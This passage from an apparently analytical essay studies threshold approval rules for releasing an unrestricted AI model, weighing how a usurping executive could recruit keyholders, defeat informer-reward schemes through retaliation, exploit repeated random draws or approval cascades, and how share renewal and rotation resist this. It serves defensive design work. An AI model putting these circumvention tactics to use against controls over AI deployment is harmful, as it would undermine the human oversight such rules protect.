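None of these accounts mentions a keyholder who knowingly helped, so the attackers apparently needed no recruits. The thefts are a serious warning about any safeguard that relies on the threshold alone, but they are very weak evidence of how many willing conspirators a usurper could find. The attackers were outsiders who hacked and deceived people, and investigators have linked several of the thefts to North Korea. An executive who wants colleagues to join a power grab has different obstacles and advantages.

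The cases also can't show how often threshold rules fail, because an attacker who gives up after failing to get a third signature doesn't make the news the way a $285 million theft does. Nobody knows how many wallets with similar rules have survived similar attempts.

### A threshold that has held since 2010

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's directory of names, shares control of the root zone's main signing key with outside volunteers. The root zone is the top of the directory, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and computers check it with a digital signature. Since 2010, ICANN has controlled the key through public ceremonies, held about four times a year at two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world who do not work for ICANN, and at least three of them must normally take part to use the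 key. The volunteers can't act alone either, because ICANN staff control the building and the safes. ICANN films the ceremonies and publishes the scripts.

Nobody has reported a misuse of the key in those 16 years. The design avoids several weaknesses seen in the thefts. The volunteers have different employers and live in different countries, and everyone in the room follows the same published script, so an organiser would find it hard to mislead one volunteer about the ceremony's purpose.

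An emergency that makes keyholders unavailable can also concentrate their keys in fewer hands. The pandemic affected all of ICANN's volunteer keyholders at once. In April 2020 they could not travel, so some posted the keys to their safe-deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. ICANN signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. The volunteers agreed to this, and it was a sensible way to keep the internet's directory working, but for one ceremony ICANN's staff held keys that the design normally keeps from them.

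The clean record is encouraging but can't prove that failure is very unlikely. If the chance of failure were the same every year, 16 years without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 17%. A usurper might also gain much more from an unrestricted AI model than from the root key, so the ceremonies may not have faced an attempt as determined as one AI keyholders might face.

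### Common causes among people

Knight and Leveson's programmers shared misunderstandings of geometry, and Bybit's signers shared an interface. Human keyholders also share employers, managers, beliefs and fears, and a usurper may have chosen them.

Six of the nine keyholders in the running example, the executives and the engineers, share an employer. If the company is close to bankruptcy, all six may lose their jobs and the value of their shares, so they have the same reason to approve something that might save it. Together they could satisfy a 5-of-9 rule, but not a 7-of-9 rule or one that requires two outsiders. This is a better reason to prefer those stricter rules than the general idea that more signatures are safer.

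A shared manager affects fewer people than a shared employer does, but affects them more strongly. Here those people are the three engineers, each of whom can also see that the other two have obeyed. A company can find either common cause by looking at its organisation chart.

Keyholders may also share an ideology, which no chart would show. People who join an AI developer may already agree that the technology is coming soon, that their company is more responsible than its rivals and that losing to those rivals would be a disaster. If an executive argues that an improper release is the only way to prevent that disaster, many of them already half accept the argument. The outside evaluator may accept it too, since evaluators often come from the same professional circles. Of the common causes here, shared ideology seems most likely to affect all nine keyholders, and appointing people from different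 companies does little about it. Appointing someone who disagrees with the company's basic outlook would do more, though that person may also refuse reasonable releases.

If the company dismisses one keyholder who refused to sign, the other eight may become afraid to refuse. An external threat, such as a government's warning that it will prosecute anyone who obstructs a release, can reach keyholders inside and outside the company on the same day, so people who share neither an employer nor a political outlook may give in together.

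If the usurper selects the keyholders, their corruption may not be independent even without an event that affects them all. Suppose 50 people are eligible to be keyholders, and five of them would sign anything the executive recommended. If the company draws nine names at random, the chance that all five are among them is about 1 in 17,000. If the executive appoints the nine and knows who the five are, the executive can make sure all five are included. In both cases, 10% of the eligible people are corruptible. A designer who treats that 10% as each keyholder's independent chance of being corruptible, and multiplies those chances together, will conclude that the keyholders are safe even though the executive has chosen enough corruptible ones to open the lock.

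## Allowing for keyholders who bargain, inform or fear retaliation

An executive who has appointed five pliable keyholders still depends on every one of them to keep quiet. The models described so far leave this problem out because they treat a corrupted party as an extension of the adversary that never changes sides. They also assume that an honest party follows the rules and leaks nothing, even when a leak would pay well and go unnoticed. Most people are somewhere in between. An engineer might refuse a $10,000 bribe but accept $10 million, and a director might join a plot, get scared and go to the police.

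Counting keyholders who bargain, inform or fear retaliation as honest overstates a safeguard's strength. Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) point out in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* that an adversary who is one keyholder short of the threshold has a strong motive to corrupt one more. But a recruit can still ruin the plot by informing, so counting these keyholders as corrupted understates the safeguard's strength.

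### Members who follow their own interests

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, replaced the two categories with three, whose initials give the model its name:

- Byzantine members may do anything, because they are broken, misconfigured or malicious.
- Altruistic members follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- Rational members break the rules whenever they gain by it.

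In the running example, a keyholder whose login details the usurper has stolen is Byzantine, a director who would refuse any bribe is altruistic, and an engineer who would accept a large enough one is rational. A zealot who would help the usurper for nothing is also Byzantine, since no fine or reward will change what he does.

Under a 5-of-9 rule, five altruistic keyholders are enough to prevent an improper release, provided nobody deceives them or steals their keys. With four or fewer, the safeguard depends on what the rational keyholders stand to gain or lose.

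Designers often guess wrong about what people want. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, give the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network. A selfish user would download files and offer none, as almost 70% of users did, but the top 1% of the computers that shared files supplied nearly half of all responses. Similarly, a company that knew only the average keyholder's attitude would know little about the one or two people a plot might depend on.

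### Whether conspirators can trust each other with the key

Suppose five conspirators under the 5-of-9 rule agree to send each other their shares simultaneously, so that each can rebuild the key. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, showed that none of them will send anything if they are selfish, with each wanting the secret above all but also preferring that as few others as possible get it.

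Each of the five could reason that withholding her share is never worse than sending it, and sometimes better. If the other four all send theirs, she will have all five shares either way, and by withholding hers she becomes the only one with the key. If any of the other four holds back, nobody gets the key whatever she does.

Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when the last one will be. Nobody has a reason to send anything useful in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that every procedure with a known time limit fails in this way.

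They also got around the problem by hiding which round matters. In the version by Abraham and colleagues, a joint computation gives each participant a fresh share in every round. The shares encode the real key with a small probability, and otherwise they encode zero. Nobody can tell which until everyone has revealed their shares. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good, so a cheat will probably never learn the key, because most rounds encode zero.

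Real rounds must be rare enough that a conspirator gains nothing by cheating. Suppose a conspirator values having the key alone at 5, sharing it with the others at 1, and not getting it at 0. If one round in five is real, cheating is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, which is no better than cooperating. The conspirators then need about five rounds. If having the key alone were worth 100 times as much as sharing it, they would need about 100 rounds, which computers could still run easily.

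A developer therefore shouldn't count on distrust among conspirators to protect a key. The procedure works only if the conspirators know roughly how much the others would gain by cheating and if messages arrive on time, but a group that has already agreed to seize power could probably meet both conditions.

The assumption that everyone wants to exclude the others fits some secrets better than it fits the rest. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who each hold a share of the location of a hidden pot of gold, where every additional finder leaves less for the rest. Keyholders might have the same reason to exclude each other from control of an unrestricted model. The assumption doesn't fit a shutdown, because a keyholder who wants a dangerous model switched off loses nothing if her colleagues want the same.

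### Agreements that survive a coalition

Game theorists usually ask whether a plan is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no one can do better by departing from it alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a small game that shows why this test is too weak when players can conspire. Everyone chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. Nobody gains by switching from 0 to 1 alone, so all choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

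Abraham and colleagues call a plan *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k members can depart from it in a way that makes even one of them better off. A gain for just one member matters because that person may control the others through threats or side payments, as an executive might control three engineers. Without such control, the members who don't gain could refuse to take part.

An older idea, *coalition-proof equilibrium*, is less demanding because it ignores any conspiracy in which some members could gain by betraying the rest. That is a reasonable way to predict which plots will last, but a safeguard should also withstand short-lived plots, since five conspirators could release a model before any of them betrays the others.

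Resilience also does not cover what happens to people outside the coalition. In another of Halpern's games, everyone at a bargaining table gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single irrational person who does so leaves the others with 0. A plan is *t-immune* if up to t members can behave in any way without hurting the others. Here t refers to the number of unpredictable members, not the threshold.

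Halpern summarises how large a group must be to do without a trusted go-between when up to k members may form a selfish coalition and t others may do anything. In general it needs more than 3k + 3t members, so ten record-keepers can cope with three troublemakers of either kind, the same as the Byzantine limit. If the members know each other's preferences and can jointly punish anyone who deviates, the group needs only more than 2k + 3t, so ten can cope with a selfish coalition of four. Knowing that troublemakers are selfish rather than malicious therefore helps only a little, and only when the others can punish them.

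### What each extra recruit costs the usurper

Suppose each person the usurper approaches reports the plot with probability q, independently of the others. If the usurper approaches k people, the chance that none of them reports it is (1−q)ᵏ. With q = 0.2, each additional person multiplies that chance by 0.8.

This overstates the usurper's chances, because it assumes that everyone who doesn't report agrees to join. Some people will refuse and say nothing, and the usurper must then approach someone else. The last column of the table assumes that each person joins with probability 0.3, refuses quietly with probability 0.5 and reports with probability 0.2, and that the usurper has eight colleagues to approach.

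| Recruits needed | Chance of silence if everyone who doesn't report joins | Chance of getting enough recruits before anyone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.007 |

The executive needs four recruits under 5 of 9 and six under 7 of 9, but only one to use several of the routes that bypass the vote. Closing those routes raises the number needed from one to four, which halves the chance of silence in the second column and cuts it by a factor of about seven in the third.

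The formula fails if the usurper can choose whom to approach. Suppose four of the executive's eight colleagues are close friends who would each report with probability 0.02, and the other four would each do so with probability 0.38. The average is still 0.2, so the formula gives a 41% chance that none of the four people approached will report. If the executive asks only the four friends, the chance is 92%.

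The executive can also test people before telling them anything. An executive who complains over lunch that the board is too timid has given the listener nothing to report, and can judge from the reply whether to go further. Anyone who knows colleagues well enough to recruit them probably also knows which of them would go to the authorities.

Requiring approval from people the usurper didn't choose restores much of the protection. If the four friends are all insiders and the rule requires three insiders and two outsiders, the executive has to approach two friends and two outsiders. That is still four recruits, but the chance that all of them stay silent falls from 92% to 37%.

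A common cause can also keep several people silent. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are so loyal that nobody would report, and that otherwise each person would independently report with probability 0.4. Each person's overall chance of reporting is again 0.2, but the chance that four people all stay silent is about 56%.

### What exposed conspiracies reveal

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used scandals that eventually became public to try to estimate how fast conspiracies leak. In the model, each conspirator has a small, constant chance p of exposing the secret in each unit of time, by accident or on purpose. If N people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in that time is 1 − (1−p)ᴺ, which has the same form as the formula above.

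Grimes's lowest estimate of p was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would very probably have been exposed within four years. For groups that shrink as members die, the original formula wrongly let the total chance of exposure fall over time, although a secret that is out can't become secret again. Grimes corrected the error and restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where the formula adds up the risk over the whole period.

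For five people plotting for a year, the same estimate gives a 1-in-50,000 chance of exposure, but it would be a mistake to apply it to them. Grimes counted very large workforces as conspirators, though most of those people may have known nothing, and this makes each person seem far less likely to leak than someone who understands the plot. Critics also object that a sample of exposed scandals leaves out conspiracies that nobody discovered, which makes exposure seem more likely than it is.

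Neither Grimes's figure nor the 0.2 used here is enough to predict whether a particular plot will leak. The formula is more useful for comparing approval rules, but only if the designer considers who the usurper's friends are.

### Paying conspirators to inform

A developer could try to raise q by rewarding informers. Yakira and colleagues propose that each keyholder pay a deposit to an *escrow*, which holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules. The escrow could be a *smart contract*, a blockchain program that no single party can alter. If five keyholders rebuild the key when they shouldn't, any of them can prove it by showing the key to the escrow. The escrow then rewards the informer and takes everyone else's deposit. Yakira and colleagues call this kind of informing *framing*, although the accusation is true.

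With a 5-of-9 threshold and deposits of $1 million, the informer receives four of the nine deposits, which is $3 million more than she paid in. The escrow destroys the other five. Each conspirator then faces this choice:

| | If nobody else tries to report | If another conspirator also wants to report |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Gains $3 million | Gains $3 million if first, otherwise loses $1 million |
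| Stay silent | Gains a fifth of what the key is worth | Loses $1 million |

If the key is worth less than $15 million, reporting is better in both columns. Each of the five keyholders can work this out in advance, so none should trust the others enough to begin.

The deposits have to be large compared with what they protect. In one of the paper's examples, 250 participants deposit 2.5 million in total to protect a lottery that takes in 1 million. The scheme also punishes innocent keyholders, because no one can tell from a rebuilt key who rebuilt it. Four keyholders who never heard of the plot would lose $1 million each, and few people would accept an appointment that carried that risk.

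In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues wanted evidence that identifies a guilty keyholder. Having the dealer sign each share is not enough. Anyone holding another person's signed share would have proof that its owner passed it on, but conspirators can delete the signatures before they exchange shares. They can also feed their shares into a secure multi-party computation, which gives them the key without revealing their shares to one another. A dishonest dealer, who knows all the shares, could also manufacture evidence against anybody.

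Their solution makes the key impractical to recover by joint computation. Recovery requires an enormous number of *hashes*, which are standard scrambling calculations. One computer can do them quickly, but conspirators who compute jointly while hiding their data from one another would take far too long. At least one of them must therefore do the work on their own machine, and so obtains data that prove another conspirator's guilt. Dziembowski and colleagues also proved that nobody can fabricate such proof against an honest keyholder, even if the dealer and all the other keyholders conspire.

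The judge that receives the proof can be a smart contract that confiscates deposits. It can also be the public, if keyholders have reputations to lose, because anyone can check evidence that is posted publicly. Public exposure might deter an outside director or evaluator, whose career depends on being trusted, more than a fine would.

The method can't help when one person controls enough shares to recover the key. If the executive has stolen four colleagues' shares, there are no accomplices who could inform. Dziembowski and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

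Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) later extended the scheme to conspirators who use a trusted third party, such as their own smart contract. Its guarantee still holds only if there is no large coalition of people who trust each other. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) shows more generally that payments can't break up a coalition whose members never harm one another. Payments can at most limit its size, and only when the secret is worth less to each person as more people learn it. The usurper who recruits only friends therefore defeats these mechanisms as well as the silence formula.

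### Finding out who took part

Conspirators who are short of the threshold might sell their shares. They could build a program, called a *reconstruction box*, that contains their shares and produces the key when a buyer adds enough other shares. *Traceable secret sharing* lets an investigator who obtains the box work out whose shares are inside.

The field is still unsettled. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that boxes defeating the guarantees of all the earlier schemes are easy to build, and proposed new schemes. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness that matters more for a company. Earlier schemes relied on an appointed tracer with secret keys, and a usurper who managed the tracer could arrange for the investigation to find nothing. In the newer version, a threshold of parties traces the box together and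 anyone can check the result. However, tracing still starts only when an investigator obtains a box, and a usurper who wants to use the key rather than sell it has no reason to let one circulate.

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about how conspirators combine their shares. Its simplest mechanism rewards the first person to prove knowledge of the secret and fines everyone else. This deters a plot only if every group able to act contains at least two people who care about the money, since each will fear that the other will report first. If any 5 of 9 keyholders can act, the mechanism can therefore cope with three who don't care about the money. With a fourth, a plot could include only one person who does, and that person could join it, report it, collect the reward and leave the innocent keyholders to pay fines.

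To avoid fining innocent people, Gong and colleagues restrict which groups can act. Suppose there are seven keyholders and only these groups of three, or larger groups that contain one of them, can recover the key:

- 1, 2 and 3
- 1, 4 and 5
- 1, 6 and 7
- 2, 5 and 6
- 3, 4 and 6
- 3, 5 and 7
- 2, 4 and 7

Any two keyholders appear together in exactly one group. If a group has conspired and two of its members, keyholders 1 and 4, report it, the third member must be keyholder 5. Under an ordinary 3-of-7 rule, the third could be any of the other five keyholders.

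The simple version of this rule can still identify the wrong person when several groups conspire at once. If everyone except keyholder 2 is involved, and 1 and 3 report first, the rule identifies 2 as the culprit. Gong and colleagues therefore use a more complicated rule that also penalises certain late reporters, to give conspirators from other groups a reason not to interfere.

Restricting which groups can recover the key makes recovery easier to block. Three absent keyholders can be enough, whereas an ordinary 3-of-7 rule fails only when five are absent. In this small example, the deterrent also works only if every keyholder responds to the payments, so a single zealot who ignores them can undermine it. Innocent keyholders still don't pay for the crime as long as there are no more than two zealots.

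All of these methods concern people who recover a key when they aren't supposed to. Under the release rule, five conspirators could follow the procedure and sign an ordinary approval, and the cryptography would show nothing wrong. A judge would need another way to tell whether a release is improper, such as checking whether it appears in a public log.

### When conspirators punish informers

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), named after the Mafia's code of silence, studies what happens when conspirators against a cryptographic system threaten informers, as criminal organisations have long done. In *smart collusion*, the conspirators set up their own contract, pay deposits into it and agree that it will punish them if anyone informs. They have the advantage of moving last, because the developer has to announce the reward scheme before they design a response.

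Without retaliation, a fairly simple scheme works. Suppose each conspirator would gain V from the plot. The developer takes a deposit slightly larger than V from every keyholder. If exactly one report arrives, the informer gets a reward slightly larger than her deposit and everyone else loses theirs. If two or more arrive, everyone loses their deposit and nobody gets a reward. Any conspirator with proof gains by reporting if nobody else has, so they won't all stay silent. Once somebody reports, at least one of the others loses more than the plot was worth to them, and because that person can foresee the loss, they should not join.

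Retaliation can defeat this scheme and every other scheme of its kind. Take five conspirators under the 5-of-9 rule, and suppose the developer collected D = $1 million from each keyholder. The conspirators set up a contract that destroys all their own deposits if even one report appears. The developer's scheme can pay out no more than it has collected, so the informer's gain has a limit:

- If it pays the informer the deposits of the five conspirators, she gains at most $4 million after subtracting her own. A retaliation deposit of $4 million each, or (t−1)D, cancels the gain.
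- If it also pays her the deposits of the four keyholders who took no part, she gains at most $8 million, and the conspirators need $8 million each, or (n−1)D.

Kelkar and colleagues give the smaller figure in their summary and prove it under extra conditions, for instance that only one conspirator has proof of the plot. The larger figure is enough whether or not those conditions hold. With either figure, no mechanism funded by keyholders' deposits is unconditionally safe, because conspirators with enough money can make informing unprofitable.

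Keeping the informer anonymous doesn't change this, because the contract punishes all the conspirators alike, whoever informed. A proof that identifies every conspirator doesn't help either. The contract doesn't have to act automatically, since the conspirators can offer a reward to whichever of them triggers the punishment.

A developer can still make retaliation expensive. The best scheme Kelkar and colleagues found collects a deposit larger than V and gives a lone informer the equivalent of all the conspirators' deposits. If the deposit exceeds V by an amount γ, the scheme withstands retaliation deposits of up to (t−1)γ from each conspirator. With t = 5 and a deposit of about $1 million:

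| What each conspirator gains from the plot | Retaliation deposit the scheme withstands, per conspirator |
|---|---|
| $0.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $0.5 million | $2 million |
| $0.9 million | $0.4 million |
| More than $1 million | None |

In the second row, an informer receives $5 million, loses her $1 million deposit and loses up to $2 million to retaliation. She ends up at least $2 million ahead, so she has a reason to report. The other four each gain $0.5 million and lose $1 million. The conspirators could promise to compensate them with the $2 million the informer forfeits, but the developer sets the deposits slightly above $1 million, so that money doesn't quite cover their losses. At least one of the four will therefore expect to lose by joining.

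Conspirators can also exploit the reward by programming a shared account to report the plot automatically and divide the reward equally among them, provided nobody else reports. This works against the simple scheme without any retaliation deposits. A somewhat larger deposit from the developer prevents it.

Kelkar and colleagues found one setting where the developer can do better. Suppose a group signs requests for outside clients and must record each one in a public log. A client who holds a valid but unlogged signature has proof of misconduct. The group's deposits can stay with the developer for as long as the service runs, so a client could wait years before informing. To keep the client quiet, the group would have to hold the client's money for just as long, and few clients would agree to that. An AI developer could use a similar rule by treating any signed but unlogged order to run an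 unrestricted model as proof of misconduct. The staff of a data centre that received such an order could then expose it. This wouldn't help against a usurper who openly logs an order under a false pretext.

The table also shows why deposits are a poor defence against a seizure of power. Each deposit must exceed what the conspirator expects to gain. For a shared cryptocurrency wallet, the developer can estimate that gain by dividing the contents by the number of conspirators. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that for some other uses nobody can put a limit on the gain, and that it may be impossible to design a good mechanism if the gain can rise suddenly. A recruit promised control of a ministry is unlikely to care about losing a $1 million deposit, and few engineers could pay a much larger one.

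The developer could instead pay rewards from outside funds, which would remove the limit on the informer's gain. But if the reward were large, five friends could stage a plot, have one of them report it and share the money.

The usurper may not need to collect any deposits. Suppose the usurper is an executive who can cancel the $4 million in company shares that each engineer is due to receive. The shares then work like a $4 million retaliation deposit that each engineer has already paid. The executive could also threaten the engineers' careers or, in the worst case, their families, and no contract limits how severe such threats can be. Friendship might also deter informers, since an informer loses her friends and perhaps sends them to prison.

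### A judge who survives the plot

Someone must also carry out the rewards and penalties after the conspirators have acted. Yakira and colleagues assume an escrow that always follows its rules. Kelkar and colleagues come closest to questioning this when they note that the party who runs a procedure for identifying culprits might join the conspiracy. None of these papers considers a plot that succeeds and then removes whoever would enforce the penalties. This risk is inferred from their assumptions, but it is hard to dismiss when the plotters want to control a government. A successful usurper can pardon the conspirators, return their deposits and use the courts to punish whoever informed.

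This changes an informer's calculation even before anything happens. Suppose she would receive $4 million if the judge survives, and suffer harm she values at $20 million if the usurper wins anyway. Leaving aside what she would gain by staying in the plot, informing is worthwhile only if she thinks the judge has more than an 83% chance of surviving, since 0.83 × 4 roughly equals 0.17 × 20. Her estimate will depend partly on how many others she thinks have already joined. The reward is therefore least persuasive when the plot looks most likely to succeed, which is when informers are most needed.

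A smart contract on an international blockchain might survive a coup that a national court would not. It could pay the informer, but it couldn't protect her from arrest or stop the new government from seizing the money. A judge in another country could offer more if the judge could also give her somewhere safe to live.

It would be better still to act before the plot succeeds. If a release takes effect only several days after the fifth approval, a recruit can report the plot while the existing courts and directors still have their authority. The delay has to apply to every route to the model, not only to the vote.

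## Allowing for a number of corrupted people that changes

A delay after the fifth approval gives recruits a few days to inform on the usurper, but the usurper may have spent years winning them over. A fault bound of four holds only while at most four keyholders are corrupted at once. The number of corrupted keyholders can rise gradually, as the usurper recruits one person a year. It can also jump from one to nine in an afternoon if the others were each waiting for someone else to join first.

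### Making stolen shares useless

A thief who copies a different keyholder's share each year has five shares after five years and can then rebuild a 5-of-9 key. The old shares still work even if the first four victims have since bought better locks.

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studied attackers of this kind, with computer viruses in mind. A *mobile adversary* corrupts different members at different times. It can control only a limited number at once, but over the years it may control each of them at some point. In the paper's model, the adversary has a fixed supply of pebbles, which it can move to different machines at the start of each round. It controls any machine with a pebble on it and can read that machine's memory. When the adversary removes a pebble, the machine restarts with clean software and fresh random numbers.

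A secret can survive this if the machines keep replacing their shares. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, found an efficient way to do this without changing the secret. In the earlier example, the key was 9, any three of five keyholders could recover it, and their shares were points on the curve 9 + 4x + 2x², modulo 17. To renew the shares, the keyholders add a second random polynomial whose constant term is zero, such as 3x + 2x². The key is the height of the curve at x = 0, where the added polynomial is zero, so the key is still 9 even though the shares have changed.

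| Keyholder (x) | Old share | 3x + 2x² (modulo 17) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 8 |

Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 use the same weights as before and get 3×3 − 3×5 + 15 = 9. A thief who has the old shares of keyholders 1 and 2 and the new share of keyholder 3 gets 3×15 − 3×8 + 15 = 36, which is 2 modulo 17. Even a thief with two old shares and two new ones learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key, exactly one old curve and one new curve fit those shares.

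If one person chose the added polynomial alone, they could work out anyone's new share from that keyholder's old one. In the method of Herzberg and colleagues, each keyholder therefore deals a random polynomial, and everyone adds up what they receive. A corrupted keyholder could sabotage the key by dealing a polynomial whose constant term isn't zero, but Feldman's published values, described earlier, expose this. The keyholders can also restore a colleague's lost share without revealing their own, so losses don't build up over the years either.

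If a key has to last five years, weekly renewal means a thief has one week, rather than five years, to steal five shares. Suppose each share has a 10% chance of being stolen in any year, independently of the others. Without renewal, a thief has about a 29% chance of collecting five of the nine shares within five years. Yearly renewal lowers that to about 0.4%, and weekly renewal to about one in a billion. The last figure is far too optimistic for a real company, because a single break-in can expose several keys at once, as it did at Ronin.

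Renewal also works only if keyholders erase their old shares. Renewal doesn't change the key, so any five shares from the same week will still rebuild it, however old they are. Ostrovsky and Yung note that protection against a mobile adversary is impossible if machines can't erase part of their memory. A company can order its keyholders to delete old shares, but it can't easily check that nobody has one on a forgotten backup drive.

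### Why a recruit survives renewal

A machine in the pebble model recovers once the adversary leaves it, but the adversary decides when to leave. If the adversary never moves a pebble, nobody detects that the machine is corrupted. Herzberg and colleagues similarly assume that an intruder is "removable", for instance by restarting the computer.

A recruited keyholder is like a machine that stays compromised. Someone who joined the plot in January can follow every renewal procedure correctly and still have a valid share in December. A usurper who recruits one keyholder a year therefore has four after four years, even if the company renews the shares every week.

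Replacing the keyholders themselves does help. Suppose the executive from the release rule keeps a permanent key, the other eight keyholders serve 18-month terms, and the executive wins over one of them every six months. Even if every recruit still has a full term to serve, the first leaves just as the fourth joins, so the executive never has more than three at once and needs four. With four-year terms, the executive could have all eight. The company has to renew the shares whenever a keyholder leaves, or a departing recruit's share will still work.

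Rotation also makes a long wait more dangerous for the usurper. To keep three recruits in place for another 18 months, the executive has to recruit three more people, and the three who left still know about the plot. If each person reports it with probability 0.2, as in the earlier example, the chance that nobody reports it falls from 51% to 26%.

The drawback of rotation is the steady need for new appointments, more than five a year here. If the executive influences them, rotation does harm, because every vacancy is a chance to appoint somebody pliable. Rotation also leaves a growing number of former keyholders who may not have erased their shares.

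### Choosing targets before or after a draw

The developer could draw keyholders at random to keep the usurper from influencing who is appointed. How much this helps depends on whether the usurper fixes their targets in advance, which *Secret Quorums* (2024) calls *static*, or is adaptive and chooses them as events unfold.

Suppose the developer draws nine of 100 eligible people to decide on a release, and five of the nine must approve it. A static usurper who corrupted five of the 100 beforehand succeeds only if all five are drawn, which has a chance of about 1 in 600,000. An adaptive usurper who learns the nine names needs to win over only five of them, so the other 91 people add no protection.

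The draw therefore has to be secret. *Algorand* (2016), which describes the design of a blockchain, calls its method *cryptographic sortition*, after the practice of choosing officials by lot. It works roughly like this:

1. The members agree on a public random number for the round.
2. Each member's computer combines that number with the member's own secret key to produce a second number, which nobody else can predict.
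3. If the second number is below a set limit, the member is on the committee, and only that member knows it.
4. The member sends a vote together with a proof of selection, which anyone can check.

According to *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025), a different committee handles each step of a round, so an attacker can't single out the members in advance. A member's influence depends on how much of the currency they hold, whereas a company would presumably give each eligible person the same chance of being selected. The company would also have to stop the usurper from choosing the public number, because a usurper with the recruits' keys could try thousands of numbers until one selected enough of them.

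Committee members reveal their identities when they vote. *Secret Quorums* points out that a fast enough adversary could then immediately corrupt a member and alter the member's records, and proposes hiding members' identities throughout the process. Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, in *YOSO* ("You Only Speak Once"), instead give each participant a role that ends after a single message. Attacking the sender afterwards gains nothing, because the sender has no further part in the protocol. The recipients still have work to do, so these protocols must also conceal who receives each message, as *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* explains.

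People are harder to hide than computers. An approver has to read the request and perhaps visit a secure room, and colleagues may notice. An executive who runs the company's messaging system may be able to see who received the request. Even if secrecy prevents a usurping executive from finding the approvers, an approver who has heard that the executive rewards helpful people can still go to the executive.

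### Twenty recruits among a hundred

Secret selection doesn't protect against people the usurper corrupted before the draw, because they will tell the usurper if they are chosen. Suppose an outside usurper has corrupted 20 of the 100 eligible people. There are about 1.9 trillion ways to draw nine people from 100. In 15,504 × 1,581,580 of these, or 1.29%, exactly five of the nine are corrupted. In 1.47%, at least five are.

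The usurper can keep trying. If each request goes to a new group, the usurper's chance of controlling at least one group passes 50% after 47 requests.

| Corrupted people among 100 | Chance of controlling one draw | Draws for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 600,000 | about 414,000 |
| 10 | 0.035% | about 1,970 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 30 | 8.9% | 8 |
| 50 | 50% | 1 |

A usurper facing a named committee of nine needs to corrupt only five people and can act immediately. If the committee is selected secretly, the usurper must corrupt many more people or wait. If everyone corrupted is a recruit who, as before, reports the plot with probability 0.2, the chance that nobody reports it is 33% with five recruits but only about 1% with 20.

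The developer controls how long 47 draws take. At one draw every three months, they take almost 12 years. If anyone can submit a request and every request triggers a new draw, a usurper who submits one each day needs less than seven weeks. The same problem arises if the developer draws a new group whenever the last one refuses, because each refusal gives the usurper another chance. A limit on repeated requests is therefore as important as the size of the pool. Keeping the same group for months would also reduce the number of draws, but it would give the usurper time to discover its members.

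Requiring seven approvals instead of five cuts the usurper's chance per draw from 1.5% to 0.013%. But three corrupted members could then block a release, and about 26% of draws would include at least three. The developer can draw again for a release, but a shutdown may be too urgent for a second draw.

All these figures hold only if the number of corrupted people in the pool stays at 20. If a single cause corrupted half the pool at once, the usurper would have an even chance on the next draw.

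### When each approval makes the next one easier

Some keyholders would refuse to be the first to sign an improper release but would sign once others had. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices of this kind, such as whether to join a riot, go on strike or walk out of a boring lecture. In the model, each person joins once a certain number of others have joined. Granovetter called that number a threshold, but *requirement* is a better name here because the number is unrelated to the t in a t-of-n rule.

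Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one needs to see one rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs two rioters replaces the person who needs one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a radical mob in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

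The same thing can happen with nine keyholders who can see each other's approvals. The executive signs first. One of the other eight will sign once one person has signed, another once two have, and so on up to eight, so all nine sign. The eight become recruits when they sign, since they know what they are approving, and the release still needs four of them. But the executive didn't have to recruit anyone beforehand in private conversations, where somebody might have refused or gone to the police.

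If the most willing keyholder will sign only after two others have, instead of one, nobody follows the executive. The executive then has to win over any one of the eight in advance, because two signatures are enough to get the rest to start signing.

| What the other eight require | Total signatures if only the executive acts | People to win over in advance to reach five |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 9 | 0 |
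| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 each | 1 | 1 |
| 3 each | 1 | 2 |
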